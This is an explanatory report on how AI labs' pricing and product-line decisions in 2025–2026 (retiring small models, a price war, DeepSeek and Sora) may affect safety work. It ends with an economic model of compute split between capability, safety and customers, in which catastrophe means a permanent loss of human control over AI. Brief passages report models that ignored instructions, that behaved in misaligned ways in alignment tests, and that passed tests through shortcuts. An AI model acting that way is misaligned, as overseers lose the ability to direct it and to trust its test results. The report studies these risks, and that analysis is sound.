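# Do AI labs' product-line decisions affect the safety and oversight of their frontier systems?

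## What AI labs sell and what counts as safety work

AI labs are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. A lab's product line is the set of models it sells at one time, with their prices and conditions of access. The flagship is the most capable model and usually the most expensive. Labs also sell cheaper models, including small, fast ones that customers buy for high-volume work. They change their product lines often, mostly for commercial reasons. Labs are also responsible for keeping their most capable systems from doing harm, and that work draws on the same money, staff and computer chips as the products. A product decision, especially neglecting or dropping the cheaper models, could therefore change how much a lab devotes to safety research, testing, monitoring and model updates.

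### Why one lab sells several models

In late 2026 Anthropic sells four classes of Claude models to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, Fable 5.2 is for demanding reasoning and long autonomous tasks, Opus 5.5 for extended programming and office work, Sonnet 5.5 for a balance of speed and ability, and Haiku 5.5 for quick, repetitive jobs such as classifying messages or extracting data from documents. OpenAI's line is similar, with Astra at the top and Sol, Terra and Luna below it. The prices here come from Anthropic's overview, OpenAI's *Flagship models* for Astra and Sol, and an OpenAI help page for Terra and Luna.

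| Anthropic model | Input / output price | OpenAI model | Input / output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 |
| | | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | from $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 |

These are token prices, in US dollars per million tokens. A token is a piece of text, roughly three or four characters long according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors. Labs charge separately for input (the customer's question and any accompanying documents) and output (the text the model produces). Output costs five times as much as input on every row of the table, and PitchBook attributes the gap to how models run, not to a choice about profit. A model can process a prompt in parallel but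 has to produce its answer one token at a time. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, as opposed to training, which creates the model.

Suppose a company wants to summarize a million customer complaints, each 2,000 tokens long, in 200 tokens apiece. This would cost about $300 with Haiku 5.5 and about $24,000 with Fable 5.2, if both used the same number of tokens. Few companies would pay the higher price for work that the small model does well enough. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* says its cheaper tiers make large-scale document analysis and the sorting of customer messages affordable to run broadly. Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model* warns customers that using Opus for a task Haiku could handle wastes tokens and slows them down.

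The token price is only a rough guide to what a task costs. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked the new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle at different "effort" settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. The drawing cost about 0.09 cents at low effort and 3.4 cents at maximum effort, some 36 times as much at the same token price. Willison also found that Haiku 5.5 splits a given text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as its predecessor did, which offsets a little of the price cut. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* says that a more capable model often needs fewer attempts and so can finish a task for less, despite its higher token price. It advises customers to start by default with the most intelligent model on general sale and turn the effort down, although Anthropic's technical documentation names Opus, one step below the top, as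 the starting point for most work.

Customers also combine models. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*, describes programming teams using Haiku as a helper to which Opus or Sonnet hands smaller tasks. A cheaper model can also do the main work and consult a stronger one. Anthropic reports that on a programming test called SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its adviser came within 10% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the price. A frontier system is a model at or near the highest capability yet reached, together with the tools and other models it works with, so a small model can be part of one, and a flaw in the small model can become a flaw in the whole system.

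### Margin and distillation

Margin is the share of a product's revenue left after the cost of providing it. Suppose, with invented costs, that a lab sells a million output tokens from its flagship model for $40 and spends $32 producing them. It keeps $8, a margin of 20%. If a million tokens from a small model sell for $0.50 and cost $0.20 to produce, the lab keeps $0.30, a margin of 60%. The flagship has a lower margin but earns more per token, and the lab would have to sell about 27 million small-model tokens to make the same $8. If the small model instead cost $0.60 per million tokens to run, the lab would lose $0.10 on every million, and its losses would grow with sales. PitchBook argues that the lowest prices on the market in 2026 are below the cost of serving.

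Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, worked from press reports of Anthropic's finances in 2025. Revenue was $4.5 billion and the gross margin was 40%, which implies that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference. The remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on training, so the company depended on investors for the rest of its budget.

The next figures came with Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, took a margin of 85% from it. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, calculated that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure. That ratio would imply a margin of about 42%, but Sacra warns against reading it as a margin because the spending covers more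 than serving customers. The difference between 40% in 2025 and 85% in 2026 may reflect a real improvement, a narrower count of costs, or both. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, add that more than 40% of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays to or earns through each one. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what a given model earns on those sales.

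Small models often get part of their ability from large ones. In distillation, a lab has a larger model answer many prompts and trains a smaller model on the answers. Willison, in *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*, noted an early commercial version: in 2024, Amazon's cloud service let customers "teach" Claude 3 Haiku using the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Anthropic’s Claude Haiku 4.5 matches May’s frontier model at fraction of cost* credits distillation for small models that match larger, older ones at practical tasks such as coding, though larger models typically have deeper knowledge. A flagship can therefore be worth training even if the lab never sells it, because the lab can sell cheaper models that have some of its ability.

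### The kinds of safety work

Safety work takes in at least six activities, and a product decision can raise spending on one while lowering it on another.

Safety researchers study how to train, inspect and control models in general, and their results may apply to products that do not exist yet, whereas testing before release concerns one particular model. Labs publish the test results in a system card, which also describes the model's risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 covers the model's safeguards, its behaviour when it works autonomously, its broad alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend), its possible welfare, its tendency to pass tests by finding shortcuts, and its potential for misuse in making dangerous weapons. This is extensive testing for a cheap model, and a lab repeats much of it for each new model it adds to its line.

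Safeguards are measures that block or limit harmful use or behaviour once a model is in service, and they can define a product. Anthropic sells its top model as Fable, with safeguards meant to make it safe for the general public, and as Mythos to trusted organisations that do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. Monitoring means watching for misuse and misbehaviour while customers use the model, and it requires records. Both products come with a condition that Anthropic may retain some data for a limited time. This condition seems to have hurt Anthropic's business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the share filing, mentions Fable's data retention among the company's troubles in a third quarter of slower growth.

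Security means protecting the lab itself, above all against theft of a model's parameters, the numbers that make it work. Updates correct or replace a model already in use. Oversight is broader than any of these activities. It means the ways a lab's staff, its board, outside testers and governments can see and correct what the models do.

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that a model under less strict protections can still do better on an alignment test. Anthropic's safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and protections, assigns models to AI Safety Levels. According to the launch text in CMSWire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Haiku 4.5*, Haiku 4.5 was placed at level 2, while the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 fell under the more restrictive level 3. Yet Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Offers Claude Haiku 4.5, a Smaller, Faster and Cheaper AI Model* reports that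 Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate of misaligned behaviour than either of them in Anthropic's automated alignment test. If Anthropic had dropped Haiku then and moved its customers to Opus, they would have had stricter protections around a model that misbehaved somewhat more often. Whether that would have been safer depends on which risk is being considered.

### Four decisions that look alike

People who write about a lab "giving up on" a model may mean quite different things, with different consequences for safety work.

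A lab can stop selling a small model, which labs call retirement. Customers then lose access and have to switch to another of the lab's models or to a competitor. The lab still has the model and can run it internally.

A less visible step is to keep selling a small model without updating it while larger models get new versions. Haiku 4.5 went almost a year without a successor and was, in Willison's words, "very much showing its age" by October 2026. Such gaps can also affect safety. Riley reports that Anthropic's tests found far fewer instances of misaligned behaviour with Haiku 5.5 than with Haiku 4.5, which customers had been using in the meantime. However, labs ordinarily stagger updates, and doing so does not by itself indicate neglect. On OpenAI's price list, for example, Astra and Sol have reached version 6.2 while Luna remains at version 6.

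A lab could also stop training small models altogether, though no leading lab has announced this. Such a lab could still serve customers who want cheap work, for instance with older models or with a large model at low effort, which is close to what Anthropic already advises. But it would have no new small models for its own use, such as running cheap automatic checks on a flagship model's traffic.

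A lab can also change the top of its product line by withholding a flagship model. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra because it frequently ignored instructions, and a day later launched GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the flagship's price, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI launches cheaper AI model, after scrapping one deemed unsafe* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. Less drastically, a lab can limit a model to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos, or keep it for internal use. Staff still have to test, monitor and secure a model that is used only internally.

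### Three hypotheses

Concentrating on flagships might weaken safety work. A lab that neglects or drops its small models loses whatever they earned and depends more on its flagship for income, so delaying the flagship for further testing costs it more. Customers may also keep using old small models that nobody is improving. If this is right, such a lab should then have fewer safety staff, less testing time or a smaller share of computing power for safety work. It should also take longer to fix known flaws in the old models and become less willing to hold back a flagship that does badly in tests.

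Selling fewer models might also strengthen safety work. With fewer models to test, monitor and update, the same staff could examine each one more thoroughly. Small models that sell at a loss also use up money and chips that a lab could put to better use. The evidence for this would be longer or broader testing of each remaining model, faster corrections, and a visible transfer of resources to safety. Savings alone would not be enough, because a lab could use the chips freed from inference to train its next flagship. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks how developers use computing power for research, training and inference.

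Alternatively, the product line might matter little compared with competition, leadership and law. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) ties price pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic partly to cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. No lab can control that pressure by changing its own product line. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow its frontier work only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. Leadership and law also affect these decisions. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of its board. On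 this view, labs with very different product lines should do similar safety work when they face the same rivals and rules, and a lab's safety work should change after a new law, a rival's release or a change of leadership even if its product line stays the same. Timing can mislead, because a lab short of money might cut its small models and its safety staff in the same month, and to outsiders one cut would seem to have caused the other.

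## What labs did with their cheaper models in 2025 and 2026

Of the leading labs, Anthropic seems to have come closest to neglecting its cheap models. It released no new small model between October 2025 and October 2026, and halfway through that period it retired the cheapest one it sold. A price war had begun by the time it released a replacement, at a tenth of the old price for most requests.

### Anthropic's cheapest tier

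Anthropic has sold four small models under the Haiku name since 2024. The retirement dates below come from *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of current and retired models. The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* and from notes the programmer Simon Willison wrote when each model came out.

| Model | On sale from | Input / output price per million tokens | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
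| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.25 / $1.25 | 20 April 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 November 2024 | $1 / $5, then $0.80 / $4 from December 2024 | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | $1 / $5 | Still on sale |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens, $0.50 / $2.50 above that | Still on sale |

Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, had expected the second Haiku to replace the first at the same price, but Anthropic charged four times as much, citing the model's "increase in intelligence", according to Tech.co's *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already*. The company cut the price by 20% a month later, then returned to $1 and $5 per million input and output tokens with Haiku 4.5. Customers with simple work could avoid the higher prices for a while, because Anthropic still sold both older models at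 their old prices, as Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*.

That option disappeared in early 2026. On 19 February, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Haiku and gave 60 days' notice that it would withdraw Claude 3 Haiku. It recommended replacing both with Haiku 4.5, which had four times the per-token price of Claude 3 Haiku. These dates apply to Anthropic's own platforms. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists a later shutdown date for Claude 3 Haiku, 23 August 2026, with access limited to existing customers until then.

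Suppose a company sends a small model a billion tokens of short prompts a month and gets back 200 million tokens. At list prices, this would have cost $500 a month on Claude 3 Haiku and would cost $2,000 on Haiku 4.5. The same number of tokens would cost $200 on Haiku 5.5, but that model splits text into more tokens, so the same text would cost about $250.

Riley reports that Anthropic puts the average saving from switching from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 at 75%. The full 90% price cut applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, which made up about 90% of requests to the older model, and the average also accounts for the extra tokens. OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, costs the same as Haiku 5.5 for short prompts. Willison notes that Luna's price does not rise until 272,000 tokens, so it is a much better deal for long documents.

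Anthropic's pricing in 2026 is hard to reconcile with its reasoning in 2024, when it held that a more capable Haiku was worth four times the price. Two years later, a far more capable Haiku cost a tenth as much as its predecessor. Its price exactly matched Luna's, which suggests that competitors' prices had come to matter more than the model's ability. That is an inference, and Anthropic has its own explanation for the year's price cuts, discussed below.

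### Whether the year without a new Haiku was a withdrawal

Between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic released no other version of Haiku, but it released six versions of Opus (about one every two months), three of Sonnet and two of Fable. These counts rely on launch dates inferred from Anthropic's list. For active models, the inferred launch date is one year before the earliest possible retirement date, because the two are a year apart wherever the launch date is known from another source. For models already being phased out, the inferred launch date comes from the version date.

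The small model fell far behind as a result. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, reported Anthropic's test results for both generations. Haiku 4.5 scored 15.7% on OSWorld 2.1, which measures how well a model operates a computer through long tasks, and Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests professional tasks done through typed commands, the older model scored zero and the newer one 39.2%. OpenAI's Luna, which went on sale two weeks before Haiku 5.5, scored 48.9% and 16.4% on the same tests. In late September, customers on Anthropic's cheapest tier were paying ten times Luna's price for a much weaker model.

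However, the gap was not unusual for Haiku. Haiku 4.5 came out 345 days after Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Haiku 5.5 came out 357 days after Haiku 4.5. But by then other models were being released faster. When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it said that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 would follow within weeks, and they did.

The retirements give little support to the idea that Anthropic was singling out its cheap models for retirement. Of the three original Claude 3 models, it retired the mid-priced Sonnet in July 2025, the expensive Opus in January 2026 and Haiku last. The 4.5 generation is following the same order so far. Sonnet 4.5 left service on 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5 is due to follow in January 2027, while Haiku 4.5 has no fixed retirement date and is still listed as "active", which Anthropic defines as fully supported and recommended. However, a lab that had lost interest in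 small models might also leave an old one running.

Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. Every model it launched in the months after April 2026 was larger than Haiku, so withdrawing Claude 3 Haiku must have freed some capacity for the upper tiers, though probably not much, because small models need fewer chips per request. This explains the retirement but not the lack of a successor. The most likely explanation for that is that scarce chips and staff went to models that earned more per token, but this is a guess.

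Anthropic never stopped selling a small model, so the gap is best described as slow updating and a temporary withdrawal from the lowest price range. For 170 days, from 20 April to 7 October 2026, the cheapest model on Anthropic's own platforms was Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens.

### The price war

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that releases open-weight models, did much to start the fall in prices. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run*, the lab made a 75% discount permanent earlier in 2026, and rivals cut their prices in response. Its small V4 Flash model came out in April at $0.14 and $0.28 per million tokens. In mid-July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled that his company would compete on price. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that he was considering cutting the price of OpenAI's flagship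 model by 75% to counter both Claude and the low-cost Chinese models.

The sequence below follows *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). The information on Terra comes from OpenAI's announcement, and the dates of the last two Anthropic launches come from Rijo.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Decision | Input / output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI | Announces GPT-5.6 Sol and the small GPT-5.6 Luna | Sol $5 / $30, Luna $1 / $6 |
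| 30 June | Anthropic | Launches Sonnet 5 at a temporary price | $2 / $10 |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Launches Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 | $5 / $25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cuts Luna by 80% and the mid-range Terra by 20% | Luna $0.20 / $1.20, Terra $2 / $12 |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Makes Sonnet 5's temporary price permanent | $2 / $10 |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Discounts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $4 / $20 |
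| 22 September | Anthropic | Launches Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Sol $2 / $10, Luna $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 28 September | Anthropic | Launches Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a week after GPT-6 Sol, which had performed poorly | $2 / $10 |
| 7 October | Anthropic | Launches Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

Luna's input price fell by 90% in three months. By the end of September, Sol, the most powerful GPT-5.6 model when Altman spoke, had a successor that cost 60% less for input and two thirds less for output.

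Anthropic resisted the price war longer than its rivals. On 1 August, Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) described it as the clearest exception, betting that developers would pay extra for safety and precision. If that reading is right, it complicates the idea that concentrating on expensive models weakens safety work, because a lab that sells safety at a premium has a commercial reason to fund that work. Anthropic gave up this position nine days later, when it dropped its planned price rise for Sonnet 5.

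For a time, the labs protected the prices of their most expensive models. *中国AI把价格打下来，美国巨头一口气降80%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, summarized a mid-August *Financial Times* report in which an industry insider described the American strategy as cutting mid-tier prices while doing whatever it took to defend the top tier. List prices in early September were consistent with this, when Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both came out at $10 and $50.

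But list prices don't include the discount labs give for cache reads, in which the model reuses text it has already processed and stored. An AI agent working on a program sends the model its whole previous conversation at every step, and Woolf estimates that cache reads make up 96% to 99% of a coding agent's spending on tokens. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use for coding, although its list price stayed the same.

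### Why prices fell

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they became more efficient and passed the savings on. In July, OpenAI reported that its Sol model had rewritten parts of the software that runs the company's models, which helped lower the cost of serving them by 20%. Sol had also run experiments that raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%, according to OpenAI. The company credited better caching and inference for the savings in its September launches. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this.

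These claims are plausible, but they cannot easily explain the size of Luna's price cut. If the two gains OpenAI quantified were independent and applied in full to Luna, they would lower its cost by about 30%. OpenAI also mentioned years of other improvements without giving figures, but most of those would have existed when it set Luna's original price. Axios noted that price cuts often come months after a launch, whereas this one came after three weeks. Sol also ran on the improved software, but its price did not change that day.

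Outside observers mostly attribute the price cuts to competition. Liu's *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026) and AFP's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) both name Chinese models as the main pressure. Woolf draws the same conclusion from a chart OpenAI published when it cut Luna's price, which compares models' quality with their cost per task. Without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Even after the cut, Luna cost almost twice as much per task as V4 Flash for similar performance, according to 观察者网, which cites figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

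Bills rose after OpenAI and Anthropic moved some business customers from fixed subscriptions to paying by use, which gave customers a reason to press for lower prices. Some companies restricted their employees' use of AI, and others, including DoorDash and Airbnb, tried different suppliers. Woolf adds that switching is easy because programmers can often change models with a single setting.

Efficiency and competition can both explain the lower prices. Lower costs let a lab cut prices further without losing money, while pressure from rivals affects how much of the savings it has to pass on to customers. The timing fits competition better, since the two companies launched cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. Outsiders cannot tell whether the lowest prices still cover the cost of serving the models. DeepSeek had just raised more than $7 billion from outside investors, which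 The Next Web says gives it room to subsidize its prices.

How lower prices affect the money available for safety work depends on how much customers use the models. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who argues that the price war is reducing both labs' ability to profit from their models. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports a more hopeful analysis from Citadel Securities, which found that cheaper tokens led customers to use so many more of them that total spending rose. Woolf reports a similar pattern at Vercel, a company that routes customers' requests to many different models, where the average cost per token fell to 43% of its April level while total spending rose.

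OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the company would have so much usage that it would not need very high margins to afford training new models. Under that plan, cheaper models help pay for frontier training, and dropping them would leave less money for it. But growth in the industry's revenue does not guarantee that any one lab's profit will grow. Altman was also talking about paying for training, not for safety.

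The September launches also came days after Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly supported slowing the development of the most advanced models. Nolan points out that the new models were not a major step up in capability, so the labs could present them as consistent with a slowdown. But Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1, its flagship from three weeks earlier. A price war can give many more users near-frontier capability even if the most advanced models do not improve.

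### DeepSeek retires its larger model

Around 10 September, DeepSeek released a small model, V4.1 Flash, and announced that it would retire V4 Pro, its previous top model. This was the opposite of what the worry about cheap models would predict. From noon Beijing time on 14 September, DeepSeek sent every V4 Pro request to V4.1 Flash and charged the lower price, which was under a quarter of the old one for input and roughly a third for output. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) takes these terms from DeepSeek's changelog. The company planned to continue this until it released a V4.1 Pro, for which it gave no date.

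DeepSeek said it made the change because Flash had "comprehensively surpassed" Pro in its own tests of performance, cost and speed, and presented this as a responsibility to users. Running one small model in place of a large one would also free chips, which may have mattered to a lab selling at very low prices, but this is speculation. The AI Downside criticizes the decision because customers who had tested their products with V4 Pro got a different model under the same name, with no way to go back. It accepts that the price cut was real and that the service kept working.

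A lab can also stop offering its largest model for commercial reasons, because a large model is expensive to run and hard to sell once a newer, smaller model outperforms it.

### OpenAI closes Sora

The clearest case of a leading lab abandoning a product was OpenAI's Sora, a video-generation app that went viral after its launch in September 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora and that ChatGPT would not generate video either. On the same day, it scaled back its plans to handle purchases.

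OpenAI's reason for closing Sora was to narrow its focus. A week earlier, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, had told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users, according to a CNBC report cited in Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. Axios inferred further motives. Sora used a lot of computing power, made no profit, and had drawn complaints from celebrities' estates and from experts on deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). Closing it removed a category of copyright and safety problems before OpenAI offered its shares to the public.

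OpenAI kept promoting its cheaper models after it closed Sora, so the closure is poor evidence that labs give up cheap products for expensive ones. Four months after the closure, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. It recommended Luna for programming, the work it had chosen to focus on, with Sol planning a job and Luna writing and testing the code. Sora cost a lot to run and brought in too little money, whereas small models serve the coding and business customers that OpenAI wanted to keep.

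### No known exit from cheap models

No leading lab is known to have announced a lasting exit from cheap models. Axios reports that in July 2026, Google released three "flash" models built for efficiency, Meta priced its new Muse Spark 1.1 aggressively, and SpaceXAI sold Grok 4.5, its most capable model for coding, at the price OpenAI originally charged for its small model, Luna.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling new small models for $0.10 per million tokens less than six months after *Claude 3 Haiku is gone. Here is what that actually costs you* (2026) described cheap models as disappearing. That April blog post, from a company offering a cost calculator, argued that AI companies were retiring their cheapest models to move up-market, and that models under $0.50 per million tokens were becoming scarce. The impression was understandable at the time, and the post even understated the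 immediate price increase, because it listed Haiku 4.5 at the lower price of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

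## How computing power is divided between customers, capability research and safety

Anthropic could have used the chips freed by Claude 3 Haiku's retirement to serve customers of its larger models, develop new models or study safety. That choice probably matters more for safety than the retirement itself, but outsiders cannot see what the company chose. An economic model and a few published figures give a rough idea of how much such a choice could matter.

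### Competition for the same chips

Running models for customers, capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods) and safety research all need computing power, or compute, and much of this work can run on the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share filing, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. According to the filing, demand for compute has historically exceeded what the company had available. When compute is short, chips assigned to one use are unavailable for the others.

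Some chips are harder to reassign from inference to training than others. Training a large model requires many chips to work in close coordination, which inference does not. According to Tom's Hardware, Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus 1 supercomputer from a mix of chip generations that made it inefficient for training, and Anthropic uses it for inference. If Anthropic stopped running a small model there, the chips would be better suited to serving other customers than to frontier training.

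Dropping a small model may not save much money either, at least at first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to huge computing bills while its customers can leave at any time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, puts those commitments at about $800 billion. The exception is compute that a lab rents for short periods. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. A lab in that position could replace some of its short-term compute with the chips freed from a small model, and spend the savings on anything.

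Freed chips will probably go to flagship customers or capability research rather than safety research, unless someone at the lab decides otherwise. A lab with large bills has good reason to offer them to customers who pay more. Anthropic also describes itself in its filing as "first and foremost a research lab", and Gan infers that it sells less inference than customers would buy so that it can keep compute for research.

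### Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one lab that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety while a regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. That is a more dangerous situation than a lab's ordinary business in 2026, but the lab faces the same basic choice.

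The three shares add up to the whole:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute used for capability research (50% in Gan's assumed baseline), s is the share for safety research (5%) and i is the share for customers' inference (45%).

Capability advances at a pace proportional to (xK)^ε, where x is the share of compute spent on research, K is the lab's total compute, and ε measures how strongly research responds to compute. In the baseline, K doubles every six months. Gan sets ε at 1/2, so halving the research share slows progress to about 71% of its previous pace. This would delay the end of the takeoff period by 4.1 months. Progress also speeds up as the lab's current model becomes more capable, because a stronger model does research faster.

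Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard, or monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is multiplied by e^(−S). Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later hazard, so knowledge gained early protects the lab for longer. Part of the hazard comes from time spent running models at each capability level, and part comes from each increase in capability, however quickly the lab makes it. Slowing down therefore gives safety researchers more time before the next level but also prolongs exposure to the current one.

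The stock of knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 5%)

Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The constant half of the formula represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, and Gan gives the example of what a lab finds out by studying models already in use. This half stays the same however many customers the lab has, so the formula would not include the loss if dropping a popular small model left researchers with less real-world use to study.

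### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

More compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two by how much service customers lose. In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth, and allows no capability milestone to arrive more than 12 months late.

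If the compute for safety comes from customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when the takeoff period ends. But the delay also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. At the allocation Gan uses for the comparison, taking compute from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers.

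Whether the extra reduction justifies the delay depends on how much compute customers can use after the takeoff period. Gan's threshold is 63.5% of the lab's total. Above it, taking compute for safety from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research, because a delay would postpone a large expansion of service. If customers could use everything that capability research released, they would receive 95% of the total, and the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. If they could use none of it, they would stay at 45%, and capability research should contribute too.

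A lab that drops a cheap model and gives the chips to safety takes that compute from customers. Gan's model supports this choice only under some conditions. If capability research already takes more than 64% of compute, or if ε is below 0.31, the lab loses less by taking compute from research, however much customers could use later. If research takes less than 42%, or ε is above 0.85, the lab loses less by taking compute from customers, even if they could use no more. Gan notes that estimates of real labs' research shares fall on both sides of 64%.

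A lab also can't use the model to decide which customers should lose service, because the model has no prices or separate product tiers. It measures service with an index that combines the amount of compute with the quality of the AI model.

### Spending on safety early

In Gan's main case, the timing of safety work matters more than where the compute comes from. If safety gets a constant 14.8% share of compute, taken from customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If customers give up the same total service but more of it early on, the probability falls to 51%. Letting the lab also cut capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point.

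The best early-spending plan Gan tested starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and gradually reduces the share to 5%. Early safety work reduces nearly all the hazard still to come, and customers lose less from it because the lab's compute and models have not yet grown. "Early" here means at low capability. The safety share reaches 5% halfway up the capability scale, which by Gan's formulas is about month 15 of 18 because progress is slow at first.

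These probabilities are outputs of a conditional scenario, not forecasts. The 75% comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offers the figure "for the sake of example". In the same example, careful regulation could reduce the risk to around 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be. If the starting risk is 25% instead, early spending lowers it to 14%.

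The size of the benefit depends heavily on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan also tested a constant safety share of 14.5% under less favourable assumptions. When safety research was a quarter as productive, the extra safety work lowered the probability of catastrophe only from 97.9% at full speed to 96.8%. When the danger after the takeoff period fell only as safety knowledge grew, the extra work lowered the probability from 99.98% to 99.25%. The fall from 75% to 51% is therefore weak evidence for anyone who doubts that more compute makes safety research much better.

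### A hypothetical example

Suppose a lab with Gan's baseline shares drops its cheapest tier, which had used a tenth of its customer compute. This frees 4.5% of the lab's total compute. The table shows what would happen if the lab put all of the freed compute into one use for the whole takeoff period.

| New use of the freed compute | Research / safety / customers | Pace of capability research | Pace of safety learning | Probability of catastrophe |
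|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% / 5% / 45% | Baseline | Baseline | 75% |
| Safety research | 50% / 9.5% / 40.5% | No change | 19% faster | About 66% |
| Capability research | 54.5% / 5% / 40.5% | About 4% faster | No change | About 76% |
| Flagship customers | 50% / 5% / 45% | No change | No change | 75% |

The figures for these cases, which Gan does not report, come from putting the new shares into Gan's equations. The probabilities depend on all the assumptions described above.

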